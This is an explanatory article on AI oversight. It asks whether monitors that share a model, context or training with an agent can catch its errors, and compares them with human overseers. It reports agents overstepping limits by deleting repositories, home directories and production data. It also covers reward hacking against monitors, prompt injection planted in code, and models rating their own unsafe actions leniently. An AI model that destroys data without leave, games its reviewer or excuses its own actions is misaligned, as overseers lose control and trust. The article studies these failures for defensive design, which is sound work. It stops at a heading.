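# Can an AI monitor be trusted to watch the system it is part of? Internal monitors and human overseers compared

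## What a monitor is, and when it is part of the system it watches

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in a loop, planning a step, taking it, looking at the result and planning the next one. Agents write software, file expense claims and manage company data, and because they sometimes make mistakes, developers usually run them under a monitor. A monitor is a person or machine that observes a system's behaviour and can flag, block or stop it. Increasingly, the monitor is another AI model, often from the same company as the agent and sometimes the same model running a second time. Developers of ordinary products now have to decide whether one part of a system can reliably catch the errors of the rest, and whether it does so better or worse than a person.

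A programmer tells a coding agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work in a code repository. The agent lists the branches on the shared server and issues a command to delete those that match a pattern. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adapts this example from the company's internal log of incidents with Claude Code, its coding agent. The request was vague, the deletion is hard to undo, and the programmer may have meant only the branches on their own machine. Before the command runs, either a person reads it and clicks "approve", or a second model reads it and allows or blocks it. Claude Code long left this decision to the person by default. In August 2026, Anthropic began moving new sessions on several of its plans to the second model, as announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

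Some agents have had no monitor to check a destructive action before it ran. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* describes an agent at the software company PocketOS that deleted a storage volume with a single call to the firm's hosting provider. The call required no confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume.

### The parts of an agent and the powers of a monitor

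Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* divides an agent into a model, a harness, tools and an environment. A monitor can attach to any of these parts. The model consists of its weights, which are numbers fixed by training. Its context is the material it is working on at a given moment, such as the user's request, its own earlier messages and the output of commands it has run. The weights stay the same between conversations, but each conversation starts with a new context. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) defines the harness as the software and configuration through which a model receives context, uses tools, keeps track of its state and affects things outside itself. In the branch example, the model writes the delete command, the harness passes it to a tool that can run it, and the repository is part of the environment.

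Monitors also differ in their powers. From weakest to strongest, a monitor may only observe, flag an action for somebody else, veto it, or shut the agent down. These powers can sit in different software from the judgement. In *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026), a design for monitoring agents, the monitors return verdicts and a separate "decision manager" acts on them. The harness holds an operation back while it consults the monitors, and somebody has to decide in advance what happens if no usable verdict arrives. A fail-closed system blocks the operation or falls back on something safer, while a fail-open system lets it run, even if the only problem is that a good monitor answered too slowly.

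The EU's AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system can monitor its operation, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system with a "stop" button or something similar. Developers can give a model nearly the same powers. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an optional mode in which a second agent answers the approval requests that would otherwise go to the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The acting model, meaning the one whose actions are under review, has the same permissions as before, but its reviewer is now more closely related to it.

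### Degrees of belonging

An internal monitor is a component of the system it watches and shares that system's model, context, training or infrastructure to some degree. The degree varies, and the easiest way to see how is to imagine the same deletion being judged by monitors that share less and less with the system.

The monitor is closest to the acting model, and has everything in common with it, when the model judges its own action in the same response. For example, the model writes the delete command along with a score for how safe the command is. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) set up this arrangement with software patches in *Self-Attribution Bias*, where the model wrote a patch and rated it in a single turn.

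The monitor is one step further removed when the user asks the model, in a later turn of the same conversation, to rate the risk of a command it has already written. The monitor and the model it watches still share weights and context. The only change is that the model rates a finished action.

A fresh instance is a new run of the same model that has not seen the conversation in which the work was produced. Khullar and colleagues used this as their baseline, presenting the same action in a new context, inside a user's message. They found that models often rated the action as safer or more correct in the two closer arrangements, so starting a new conversation makes some difference even though the weights are the same. A new conversation does not prevent every failure, however. Tom's Hardware, in *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, reported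 a case from August 2026 in which Anthropic's model Claude Fable wrote a script for deleting temporary files and ran a new copy of itself to check the result. The harness then switched to an older model, which ran a test of the safeguards. The review had looked at the script, but it was the cleanup step of the test that deleted the developer's home directory.

The next case is a monitor that runs on a different model from the same developer. When Anthropic first described its classifier for Claude Code, the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It was a sibling of the acting model if the user had chosen one of the company's larger models as the agent, but a fresh instance of the same model if the user had chosen Sonnet 4.6. How internal a monitor is therefore depends on both the monitor and the model it watches.

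A monitor from another developer shares neither weights nor owner with the agent it watches. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes two models that a company could place around somebody else's agent, Meta's Llama Guard 4 and the Qwen team's Qwen3Guard. Each reads a written policy and answers "safe" or "unsafe". Some of the monitor's training data probably still overlaps with the agent's, since developers draw on much of the same public text. This can lead to shared errors, which are mistakes that both make because of a common cause. Another drawback is that such guard models are often tied to their own list of harms, and the ones in that benchmark had no category for an agent hijacked by planted instructions.

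A fixed rule has no weights and no training. Claude Code lets users write "deny" rules, which, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, block an action in every mode, even the one that skips permission prompts. A rule against deleting branches on the server would have stopped the command in the example whatever reasons the agent gave, but it would also stop every deletion the user wanted. Fixed rules handle many routine actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, where fixed limits let the agent work freely, and the reviewing model saw only the other 720.

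The last kind of monitor is the human overseer, a person who watches the system and has the authority to intervene. The overseer shares no weights with the agent, but normally sees the deletion only as the harness displays it, perhaps next to the agent's own description of what it is doing. The overseer may also work for the company that built the agent.

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal numerical states rather than its text. Although it is trained separately, it is closely tied to the model it watches because it depends on that model's weights and context.

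| Who judges the deletion | Context | Weights | Training data | Infrastructure | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same response | shared | shared | shared | shared | shared |
| A later turn | shared | shared | shared | shared | shared |
| A fresh instance | what the harness passes on | shared | shared | usually shared | shared |
| Another model, same developer | what the harness passes on | different | large overlap likely | usually shared | shared |
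| A model from another developer | what the harness passes on | different | some overlap likely | varies | different |
| A fixed rule | the proposed action | none | none | usually shared | whoever wrote the rule |
| A person | what the screen shows | none | none | works through the harness | the user or an employer |

A monitor can be close to the agent in one column and far from it in another, so "internal or external?" is a poor question. A fixed rule is very different from a language model, yet it often runs on the same machine as the agent. Anthropic blocks changes to the agent's own permission settings by default, which only makes sense if the agent might be able to reach them. Monitors on the same rung can also receive different context. Anthropic removes the agent's messages and tool output from its classifier's input, while the Codex reviewer receives both but no hidden reasoning.

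Where to draw the edge of the system is also partly a choice. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) give the example of an automated production line with a human quality inspector at the end. The same factory can be described as a machine with a separate overseer or as one system with a human component. Manheim and Homewood think the choice still matters in practice because it affects how people manage the system. That seems right, and it applies to the branches. "The agent tried to delete them" and "the agent and its reviewer together deleted nothing" can both be true, but they suggest different fixes.

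### Monitoring, control and audit

The same paper distinguishes control from oversight, two terms that regulations tend to conflate. Manheim and Homewood use "control" for what happens before or during operation to prevent failures. Oversight happens after the fact, or at the level of policy and governance, and aims to detect problems, repair them or improve incentives. (Researchers also use "AI control" for a narrower programme on models that may be working against their developers.) Monitoring, as the term is used here, overlaps with both. A monitor with a veto exercises control in their sense, while one that can only raise a flag depends on someone else to exercise it.

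In the branch example, pure control would be a server that refuses deletions from the agent's account, which leaves nothing to judge. Monitoring means that someone or something checks the particular command before or while it runs. An audit is a review of the record the next morning. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes such records: logs of user prompts, approval decisions, tool results and blocked network requests, which an AI triage agent reads after a security alert and summarises for the security team. Logs can explain what an agent was trying to do, but how much an audit helps at the time depends on whether anyone can reverse the action. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* relays a developer's account, posted on Reddit and since removed, of a coding agent that deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes and then admitted it to him. By his account, the agent had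 detected its own error, but it had also destroyed the stored history that he would have used to recover the files.

### Misses, false alarms and rare harms

A monitor can make two kinds of error. A miss is a harmful or wrong action that it lets through, and the miss rate is the share of all harmful or wrong actions that it misses. A false alarm is a harmless action that it flags or blocks, and the false-alarm rate is the share of all harmless actions that it flags or blocks. A stricter threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms.

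A monitor's false-alarm rate depends on whether one counts single actions or whole sequences. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the false-alarm risk as the probability that the monitor raises an alarm at any step even though the whole sequence is safe. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1% per action has about a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in a sequence of 100 harmless actions, if the alarms are independent.

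The larger surprise comes from how rare harmful actions are. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful, and a monitor misses 10% of the harmful ones and falsely flags 1% of the rest. It catches 90 and lets 10 through. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless actions. That makes 1,089 alarms, of which 90 are real, or about 8%. In general, with p for the share of actions that are harmful, m for the miss rate and f for the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

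p(1 − m) / (p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f).

A monitor that missed nothing would raise the share of alarms that are real only slightly, to 9%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 47%. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* argued in 2000 that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for a detector in computer security when intrusions are rare. At two minutes per alarm, a person would need 36 hours to review all 1,089 alarms, and eleven out of twelve would be false.

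Measurements on agents look much the same. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested a detector with an AUROC of 0.879, meaning it ranked a hijacked run above a clean one about 88% of the time. With 2% of runs hijacked and the threshold set to catch about 80% of them, the detector raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. The share of alerts that were real was 11.7% when the harmless runs were all ordinary, and fell to 3.9% when they were hard to tell from attacks.

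Tests can easily hide this. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports one set of runs in which between 97% and 99% of a detector's flags were correct, but the agent had failed in 144 of the 165 runs, and the paper points out that no real deployment has such a failure rate. It recommends setting the threshold by the number of alerts that the people on duty can handle. This is sensible, but it means that a team's staffing determines how many harmful actions get through.

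### What "trusted" has to mean

Whether anyone can trust the monitor in the branch example combines three separate questions, and a monitor can do well on one and badly on another.

A monitor is competent if it can tell a harmful deletion from a harmless one when shown the command in a neutral way, with enough information. Miss and false-alarm rates measure this. Manheim and Homewood treat the ability to detect failures as the precondition of all oversight. They add that more review helps when human reviewers are merely fallible, but not when they lack the understanding to recognise the failure. The same presumably applies to adding more copies of a model.

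A monitor should be impartial, giving the same verdict whoever issued the command. It could be excellent at judging other systems' deletions but lenient towards its own. Trębacz and colleagues see a risk in letting agents approve their own actions, because developers optimise the main agent to finish the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval step as another obstacle. A programmer who wants to get on with the work is under some of the same pressure.

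A monitor's competence and impartiality are of limited use to a developer who has no evidence of them, and that evidence is hard to get. Developers often test monitors on fixed examples from elsewhere, and Khullar and colleagues found that such tests can make a self-monitoring model look more reliable than it is on actions it has just produced. Real harmful actions are scarce. Anthropic had 52 to test its classifier on, because each one required an agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to record and label it. Human overseers are hard to assess for a different reason, which is that the log records that the person clicked "approve" but not whether they read the command.

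## The arguments for and against letting a part police the whole

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, proposed an internal monitor for minds in *B-BRAINS*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind* (1986). He divides a brain into two parts. The A-brain's inputs and outputs connect to the outside world, while the B-brain's connect only to the A-brain. B can detect when A keeps repeating itself, seems confused or has got lost in detail. It can then suppress some of A's activity or push A towards a broader view.

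B can do this without knowing what A is trying to achieve. Minsky compares it to a management consultant, who can assess how clients go about their work without having learned their profession. If he is right, a monitor can be much simpler than the system it watches. Seth Herd, who modelled brain function for about 23 years before turning to AI alignment, offers some modern support for this in *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop*. He reports that Kargupta and colleagues (2025) compared people thinking aloud with the written reasoning of 18 models on the same problems. The models often rechecked claims they had already verified, which is the kind of loop a B-brain could spot. Herd also describes Meta-R1, a 2025 system in which a separate process monitors a reasoning model and makes it stop. This saved effort and sometimes improved accuracy.

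Minsky saw that B could also raise false alarms. If A is adding up a long column of numbers, B may mistake the repetition for a loop and interrupt. Missed problems are more serious. When the agent deletes branches from the shared server, nothing loops, so a B-brain would find nothing wrong. To catch the problem, a monitor has to know something about the repository and about what the programmer wanted.

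### Fresh instances as reviewers

Herd proposed a monitor with that kind of knowledge in *Internal independent review for language model agent alignment* (2023). Before an agent carries out a plan, the harness asks a fresh instance of a model how the plan could fail, or what its worst side effect would be. Other instances estimate how likely each bad outcome is, and ordinary code averages the estimates. The agent then revises the plan, or asks a person if the likely harm exceeds a threshold. Herd compares the agent to a committee and the reviewer to a newcomer who reads each plan. The committee can influence the newcomer only through how it writes the plan.

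He expects this to add little work for developers, because they will want a review anyway to catch plans that won't work, and the same review can also check for harm. It also uses the model's full ability for safety. A model that can devise a subtly harmful plan can presumably recognise one too, whereas a small classifier may fall behind as models improve. Finally, an instance trying to do harm would have to outwit several others of equal ability. This last reason is the weakest, since it assumes that the others lack whatever flaw produced the plan.

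One commenter on Herd's post added that developers could test the reviewing component separately, as much as they liked. Another objected that a model's plans may draw on intuitions that language cannot express, which a review conducted in language would miss. The commenter also noted that the reviewer has its own biases, and that properly reviewing a complicated plan might require loading dozens of textbooks into the context, which would take a lot of compute. Herd accepted that the solution was imperfect, but replied that almost all of these limits apply to any AI that people are likely to build soon, and that agents which reason in language are at least easier to inspect. His reply gives a reason to prefer such agents, but it doesn't make their internal review more reliable. Herd himself concluded that internal review was not reliable enough for an agent to run autonomously, and wanted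 it used alongside safety training and external review by people and other AI systems.

In later work on what he calls "System 2 alignment" (after psychologists' term for slow, deliberate thought), Herd places the review before every tool call and every change to the agent's goals or memory, and more important decisions get more effort. He prefers a separate reviewer because a planner asked "do you really want to do this?" will usually answer yes.

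Herd also asks whether the agent would treat such a review as a valued conscience or as a meddling "thought editor". If the review is part of how the agent decides, a veto changes what it tries to do next, but if the harness imposes the review from outside, the agent may keep its aim and come back with another plan. Herd admits he has no good way to enforce an outside reviewer's decision on a thoroughly trained agent, since inserting a "no" into its context and letting it resume may not work at all. The trade-off is that the more the review resembles the agent's own conscience, the more the reviewer has in common with the agent, and the less its agreement is worth.

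### The case against

The main worries about internal monitors fit into a short argument:

1. A part made with the whole carries the whole's faults.
2. What the system can influence, it can corrupt.
3. A monitor able enough to judge the system needs watching itself.
4. Therefore, the monitor's approval adds no assurance.

A fresh instance of the agent's model shares any false beliefs and blind spots that came from training, but not the faults that arose during the agent's conversation. Herd thinks many bad plans will start during the conversation. In a long chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts), the model can reason its way into a bad goal or be hijacked by something it has read.

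Even a fault in the weights may affect the two roles differently, because avoiding a mistake and recognising one are different tasks. Zhang and colleagues (2025), whose work Herd discusses in *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop*, trained simple classifiers on the internal states of reasoning models. They found signals that correlated with whether an answer was correct, but the models made little use of them. However, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models criticising their own work often repeated the same error, though a modest amount of training in criticism helped a lot. This suggests that only some faults carry over from one role to the other, and only measurements of leniency and shared errors can establish the proportion.

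The claim about influence is too strong. A monitor is supposed to give different verdicts when the agent does different things, so a monitor that the agent could not influence at all could not observe it. The concern should be influence through something other than the facts of the action. The agent may write some of the text that the monitor reads, or have access to the machine and settings on which the monitor runs. Developers can limit both kinds of influence, as Anthropic does when it withholds the agent's messages from its classifier and blocks changes to the agent's permissions. Minsky's *B-BRAINS* raises a related concern that the entire system might become unstable if A and B watched each other too closely, which is an argument for having only one of them watch the other.

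Minsky also noticed that a builder need not stop at two levels, since a C-brain could watch the B-brain, and so on. The claim that an able monitor needs watching applies to a reviewer that judges whether the programmer wanted those branches deleted, but hardly to a monitor that only detects loops, which needs little ability. How badly a monitor needs watching also depends on its powers. The agent can delete branches, while a reviewer that answers only "allow" or "block" cannot. The reviewer's worst mistakes are to approve a deletion that would have gone ahead without it or to block a harmless one, so a developer has a reason to keep it even without a good answer to who checks it.

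### Training an agent against its reviewer

The most serious objection to Herd's proposal is that training gives the agent another kind of influence over its monitor. A commenter on *Internal independent review for language model agent alignment* asked whether the reviewer would produce a danger score for training the agent. If so, training would reward the agent for satisfying the reviewer by whatever means worked. Herd replied that the review applied to decisions and involved no training signal, because language model agents did not keep learning by adjusting their weights. He hoped developers would not add reinforcement learning (training by reward) to a running agent. That would bring back all the problems of optimising for a goal that nobody has carefully defined.

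The commenter shared the hope but was pessimistic, because such training seemed an obvious way to make agents more capable. The commenter instead proposed freezing the weights at deployment and using the reviewer only afterwards, so that its verdicts could never affect the weights.

The commenter's pessimism was reasonable. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a method in which one model judges another's answers against written safety rules, and the judgement is used as a training reward. Herd later discussed this method. The judge used in training need not be the monitor used in deployment, but developers clearly do use reviewing models' judgements as rewards.

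In a lecture on training from human feedback, Lambert describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues (2023) that shows how this can go wrong. They trained a model against one scorer, the proxy, and also graded its output with a "gold" scorer that stood in for true quality. The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. With larger proxy scorers, the gold score fell later and more gently, but it still fell. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) extends the point to monitors that read a model's chain of thought. The model is maximising the reward it gets, which differs from the one its developers intended, even if it can be described as the monitor's adversary. On this view, a better monitor makes the unwanted solution harder to find but doesn't remove it.

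Herd's proposal therefore depends on keeping the reviewer's verdicts out of training, and that separation can fail by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses a case in which grades on a model's chain of thought accidentally entered its reinforcement learning. Redwood thought the model's reasoning would probably still reveal damaging actions, so the accident may have done little harm to monitoring. But because such accidents can happen, somebody has to check a developer's claim that it kept the verdicts out of training.

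A developer can also keep one reviewer out of training and use it only as a check. As Lambert recounts, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) split their data on human preferences in half and trained a separate scoring model on each half. They trained the assistant against one scorer, then graded it with both. If the assistant's marks keep rising only on the scorer used in training, it has overfitted to that scorer. The same precaution would suit monitors, although two scorers built from similar data may still share some weaknesses.

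### Why the conclusion does not follow

Suppose every premise is true in its more reasonable form: the monitor shares many of the agent's faults, the agent can sometimes sway it, and nobody watches it. The agent attempts 100 harmful actions. Seventy come from faults the monitor shares, and it approves all of them. Of the other 30, it blocks 20. Its miss rate is 80%, which is terrible, but it has still prevented 20 harmful actions. The conclusion would follow only if the monitor failed every time, and the premises don't show that.

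The value of an approval can also be worked out as a probability. As before, let p be the share of actions that are harmful, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate. Once the monitor has approved an action, the probability that it is harmful is

pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f)).

The chance that an approved action is harmful equals the base rate p only when the monitor's miss rate m equals 1 − f, where f is its false-alarm rate. The monitor then approves harmful and harmless actions at the same rate. A monitor that does better than that provides some assurance, though perhaps not much. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and the false-alarm rate is 1%, approval by a monitor that misses 80% of harmful actions lowers the risk to about one in 1,240. With a miss rate of 10%, the risk falls to about one in 9,900.

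Such a monitor can still be useless or even harmful. It helps only by catching failures that nothing else catches, so it adds nothing if a fixed rule already stops the same 20 actions. It does harm if it displaces a better check. Suppose the programmer used to read each command and caught 40 of the 100 harmful ones, but stops reading once the monitor is in place. The number that get through rises from 60 to 80. This objection seems better than the four-step argument, but it applies only to replacing other checks with an internal monitor, not to adding one and keeping the rest.

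### What a system cannot prove about itself

Real results limit how far a system can verify itself, but they rule out less than the general principle that no system can do so. People sometimes use that principle to support the claim about inherited faults.

Karl Popper argued in 1950 that a calculating machine cannot fully predict its own future. Making the prediction takes time and changes the machine, so a complete prediction would have to include the machine's state at the moment it finishes predicting. But the machine can finish describing its state at a given time only after that time has passed. A second machine can therefore predict things about the first that the first cannot, although it cannot fully predict its own future either. A monitor can still examine a command that the agent has already written.

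The results in logic concern formal theories, which consist of axioms and rules for deriving proofs. Kurt Gödel showed that if a theory is consistent, includes basic arithmetic and has axioms that a computer could list, it cannot prove its own consistency. Martin Löb later proved a more general result. Write □P for "the theory proves P". Löb's theorem is that

if the theory proves □P → P, then it proves P.

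A theory can prove □P → P, the Claim that P is true if the theory proves it, only if it can already prove P. Gödel's result follows when P is a falsehood such as 0 = 1. The formula then means that the theory is consistent, so a theory that proved it would also prove that 0 = 1.

A monitor might approve an action only after proving that it is safe. If the monitor could also prove, for every action, that if it proves the action safe then the action is safe, then by Löb's theorem it could prove every action safe, including deleting a company's backups. A monitor of this kind therefore can't fully certify itself, but finding particular errors is still possible. A simple program can check a given proof line by line, and if a theory contains a contradiction, a program that works through all the theory's proofs will eventually reach it. An unsuccessful search, however, doesn't show that the theory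 is free of contradictions.

Gödel's incompleteness theorems apply to language models only as an analogy, because the models don't reach their judgments by formal proof. Even if the theorems applied directly, an outside monitor would face the same limits. A stronger theory can prove that a weaker one is consistent, but it can't prove its own consistency.

### Damage that removes its own alarm

Defenders of internal monitoring face a harder case in neurology. After a stroke that paralyses one side of the body, some patients are unaware of the paralysis and insist they can still move that side, a condition called anosognosia for hemiplegia. *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* describes patients who claim they can walk or climb stairs. Even when confronted with their failure to make a movement, they often deny the disorder or claim to have moved.

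Berti, Bottini and colleagues (2005), in *Shared Cortical Anatomy for Motor Awareness and Motor Control*, mapped the brain damage of patients who denied their paralysis. Denial was associated with damage to areas that programme movements, particularly the premotor cortex. The researchers suggested that the brain may monitor a function with the same network that performs it. If so, a single injury can remove an ability and prevent the patient from noticing the loss.

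Fornia, Puglisi and colleagues (2020), in *Direct electrical stimulation of the premotor cortex shuts down awareness*, produced a similar effect for a few seconds at a time. Their 12 patients were awake during surgery for brain tumours and kept turning a small handle with the right hand. Eight of them also said "OK" while all was well and "STOP" if they noticed difficulty. The researchers applied a current that stopped the hand. When they stimulated the somatosensory cortex, which processes touch and the sense of the body, patients said "STOP" in all ten trials. When they stimulated the premotor cortex, patients kept saying "OK" in eight of nine trials while the hand lay still. The other four patients each reported just after a single trial of premotor stimulation, and all wrongly said that they had kept moving.

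The experiment was small and had no catch trials, which are dummy trials that help rule out habitual answers, but its results are useful for anyone who tests monitors. The outward failure was the same in both conditions, yet the patients missed 12 of 13 failures with one cause and none of ten with the other. The pooled miss rate of 52% describes neither condition. Similarly, a developer who tested an internal reviewer only on faults it does not share with the agent could measure a miss rate near zero and learn nothing about the faults it does share.

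Researchers disagree about how far the brain's monitor shares the systems that control movement. *The neurological implications of metacognition* takes the opposite view from Berti and colleagues, arguing that self-monitoring must run independently of the systems for action because patients can still plan movements while unaware of their paralysis. *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome*, which examined 174 stroke patients, traced the condition to three systems, only one of which belongs to motor control, while the other two serve emotion and attention. *Updating beliefs beyond the here-and-now* leaves it open whether the monitor fails to detect the paralysis or the patient fails to revise a belief. In an AI system, these two faults would need different repairs, since a monitor that receives no signal needs better access, while one that disregards the signal needs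 better judgement.

A patient with anosognosia may also be unaware of one deficit and fully aware of another, according to *Multiple Network Disconnection in Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*. *Metacognition and Perspective-Taking in Alzheimer's Disease* recounts two cases in which patients became aware of their paralysis after watching themselves on video, one 15 days after the stroke and the other 89 days after. *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke* found mixed results for treatments in general, but it reports improvement from video feedback and suggests that a third-person view bypasses the impaired monitoring. These patients judged the video with the same damaged brain, which loosely parallels showing a model's plan to a fresh instance of that model. This gives some reason to expect that changing how the evidence is presented can help even when the judge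 stays the same.

### The same argument about a person

The reviewer could instead be a person who works for the company that built the agent and approves the agent's actions based on its own summaries. Her idea of what counts as dangerous comes partly from the company, so she may overlook a risk that the company also overlooked when it trained the agent. Every summary the agent writes influences her. If she is capable enough to judge its work, she is also capable of cutting corners, which is one reason companies have managers and auditors. By the four-step argument, her approval adds no assurance either. Few people would accept that, so anyone who uses the argument against an AI monitor needs to explain why it doesn't apply to her.

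Training against the monitor can also happen with human overseers, because developers train models on people's approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, published in 2025, claimed that such training can teach models to mislead the people who judge them. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published in ICLR Blogposts, reports major bugs in the experiments, corrects them in one case and finds no support for the original claim. It does not dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but how much models actually learn to do so remains uncertain.

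The person has one clear advantage over a fresh instance because she doesn't share the agent's weights or the blind spots that come with them. How much this helps depends on what she looks at. In *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop*, Herd warns that if models get better at complex reasoning but not at finding their own mistakes, people will accept more errors that they don't understand well enough to refute. She is likely to approve the deletion if she reads only the agent's account of the "old" branches, but if she opens the repository, she may find that a colleague was working on one of them that morning.

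## Partiality: how models judge work they take to be their own

A monitor is partial if its verdict on an action changes when only the apparent author changes. Suppose a model rates the command that deletes the "old" branches at 8 out of 10 for risk when the command comes from an unnamed source, but at 3 when it stands in the model's own earlier message. The model's partiality on that command is five points. Over a set of actions, it is the average of

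risk rating as somebody else's action − risk rating as the model's own action.

A positive average means that the model is more lenient with itself than with others, which Khullar and colleagues call self-attribution bias, and a negative average means that it is harsher.

A model that rates the deletion at 3 in both cases is incompetent but impartial. An incompetent monitor needs more ability or information, while a developer may be able to remove partiality just by hiding who the author is. Self-preference is a separate tendency to favour one's own output when choosing among several. It can be justified, because a strong model that picks its own answer over those of weaker models may be right. Tests of self-attribution bias do not involve such a choice, because the action is the same in every condition.

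### One action in three places

Khullar and colleagues tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They separately varied where the model rated an action (in the same response, in a later turn or in a new context) and whether the model had actually just generated that action or received it from another source.

In the main coding task, a model wrote patches for real software issues and rated how correct each one was. The project's own tests then showed which patches worked. The researchers chose issues that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that there would be many wrong patches to detect.

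They summarised the ratings with the AUROC, the area under a curve (the ROC curve) that plots the share of failing patches a monitor catches against its false-alarm rate as the threshold changes. Here it is the chance that a failing patch gets a worse rating than a passing one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. In a new context the area was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 when the model rated its patch in a later turn and to 0.89 when it did so in the same response. Put another way, the monitor got about one pair in 100 in the wrong order in a new context, eight in a later turn and 11 in the same response. (The paper's text and one of its captions disagree about whether the model rating its own work was Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-5.)

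The area dropped because the model raised its ratings of failing patches more than its ratings of passing ones, and no threshold can fully correct for that. If it had raised all its ratings by the same amount, the order of the patches and the area would have stayed the same, and a developer could have compensated with a stricter threshold.

A second coding task concerned security. The researchers planted comments in the code that asked for something unsafe, a form of prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads). They kept only the patches in which the model had complied, so every approval was a miss. In one setting, self-attribution made the monitor five times more likely to approve such a patch.

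In a simulated office where an AI assistant could forward confidential documents to outsiders, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a disclosure at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new context but at 0 when the disclosure was its own. The opposite pattern was five to ten times rarer.

The bias did not appear for every model in every setting. The paper's ranking by average shift shows seven of the ten models as self-critical on essays they had not written, although its text describes self-favouring shifts as more common. Khullar and colleagues also used short tasks and did not test long sessions in which an agent takes many steps. Their models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact figures may not carry over to current agents.

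The researchers varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do and found no consistent effect on the bias. Where longer reasoning did weaken the bias, they suspect it was because the exchange looked less like the model's own work.

Stating the author made little difference either. In a new context, the researchers labelled an insecure patch as the model's own, labelled it as another model's, or gave no author. A model's average ratings typically varied by no more than half a point across the three conditions. The bias appeared when the patch was in the model's own turn and the model had actually generated it. Telling a model that it wrote a patch does little to create the bias, so a developer who tells it to judge the patch as if a stranger wrote it may do equally little to remove the bias.

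People behave in a comparable way. Khullar and colleagues point to commitment bias, in which people put more into a failing course of action because they started it, and to choice-supportive bias, in which they remember the option they chose as better than it was. Organisations usually respond by giving the review to somebody else. Developers can also start a new conversation, which makes a model forget that it wrote the work, something no organisation can do with a human author. The similarity is in behaviour, though, and the researchers leave the cause in models to future work. They add that such leniency resembles collusion between an agent and its monitor even though the models they tested are very unlikely to be scheming, so a developer who finds it should not take it as proof of scheming.

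### Why tests on supplied examples mislead

A developer who wants to know whether a model can check its own patches will probably start with patches that are already labelled, place each one in the conversation as if the model had written it, and compare the model's ratings with the labels. In the coding task, this test gave an area under the curve of 0.99 for both the same-response and later-turn formats, as good as in a new context. The bias largely vanished because the model had not written the patches.

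An invented example shows what this does to a threshold. Suppose the correctness ratings of failing patches in the test collection follow a bell curve with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.2. The developer blocks every patch rated below 5, which catches about 95% of the failing ones. In deployment, the model rates its own failing patches one point higher on average. The same threshold now catches about 80% of them, so the miss rate rises from about 5% to about 20%.

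The obvious remedy is to have the model generate the test actions in the same harness and conversation format that it will use in deployment. This is practical for patches, because automatic tests can identify the ones that failed, but much harder for deletions or leaked documents, because real cases are so scarce. Evaluators are therefore most tempted to use supplied examples where misses do the most harm.

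Developers also have reason to ask for the rating in the same conversation, because a follow-up question is easy to add and reusing the model's earlier processing saves money. Khullar and colleagues think this probably makes the model a worse monitor.

### Preference for familiar text

Research on self-preference came first. According to Khullar and colleagues, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng showed in 2024 that GPT-4 could recognise text it had generated, and linked this recognition to a preference for that text. This seemed to show that a model detects its own authorship and rewards it.

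*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) offered a simpler explanation. It related a judge's scores to the text's perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts the text. Judges gave higher scores to text with lower perplexity, whether or not they had written it. A model's own output usually has low perplexity for that model, so a preference for predictable text would look like a preference for its own work.

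Some of the apparent bias also comes from error. A judge that cannot solve a problem is likely to misjudge every answer to it, including its own wrong one. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrects for this by comparing how a judge votes when its own answer is in the pair with how it votes on a similar pair without it. After this correction, only 51% of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant, though these accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference measured.

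*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with known answers to separate justified from harmful self-preference. Stronger models favoured their own answers more, but much of this was justified because those answers were better. Harmful self-preference persisted most when the judge itself did badly on the question. Long reasoning before the verdict reduced it, which seems to conflict with the result for self-attribution bias. A likely reason for the difference is that a judge comparing two answers can use the extra reasoning to solve the problem, while a model rating its own patch in the same conversation still sees the patch as its own work.

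### Errors in the model's own reply

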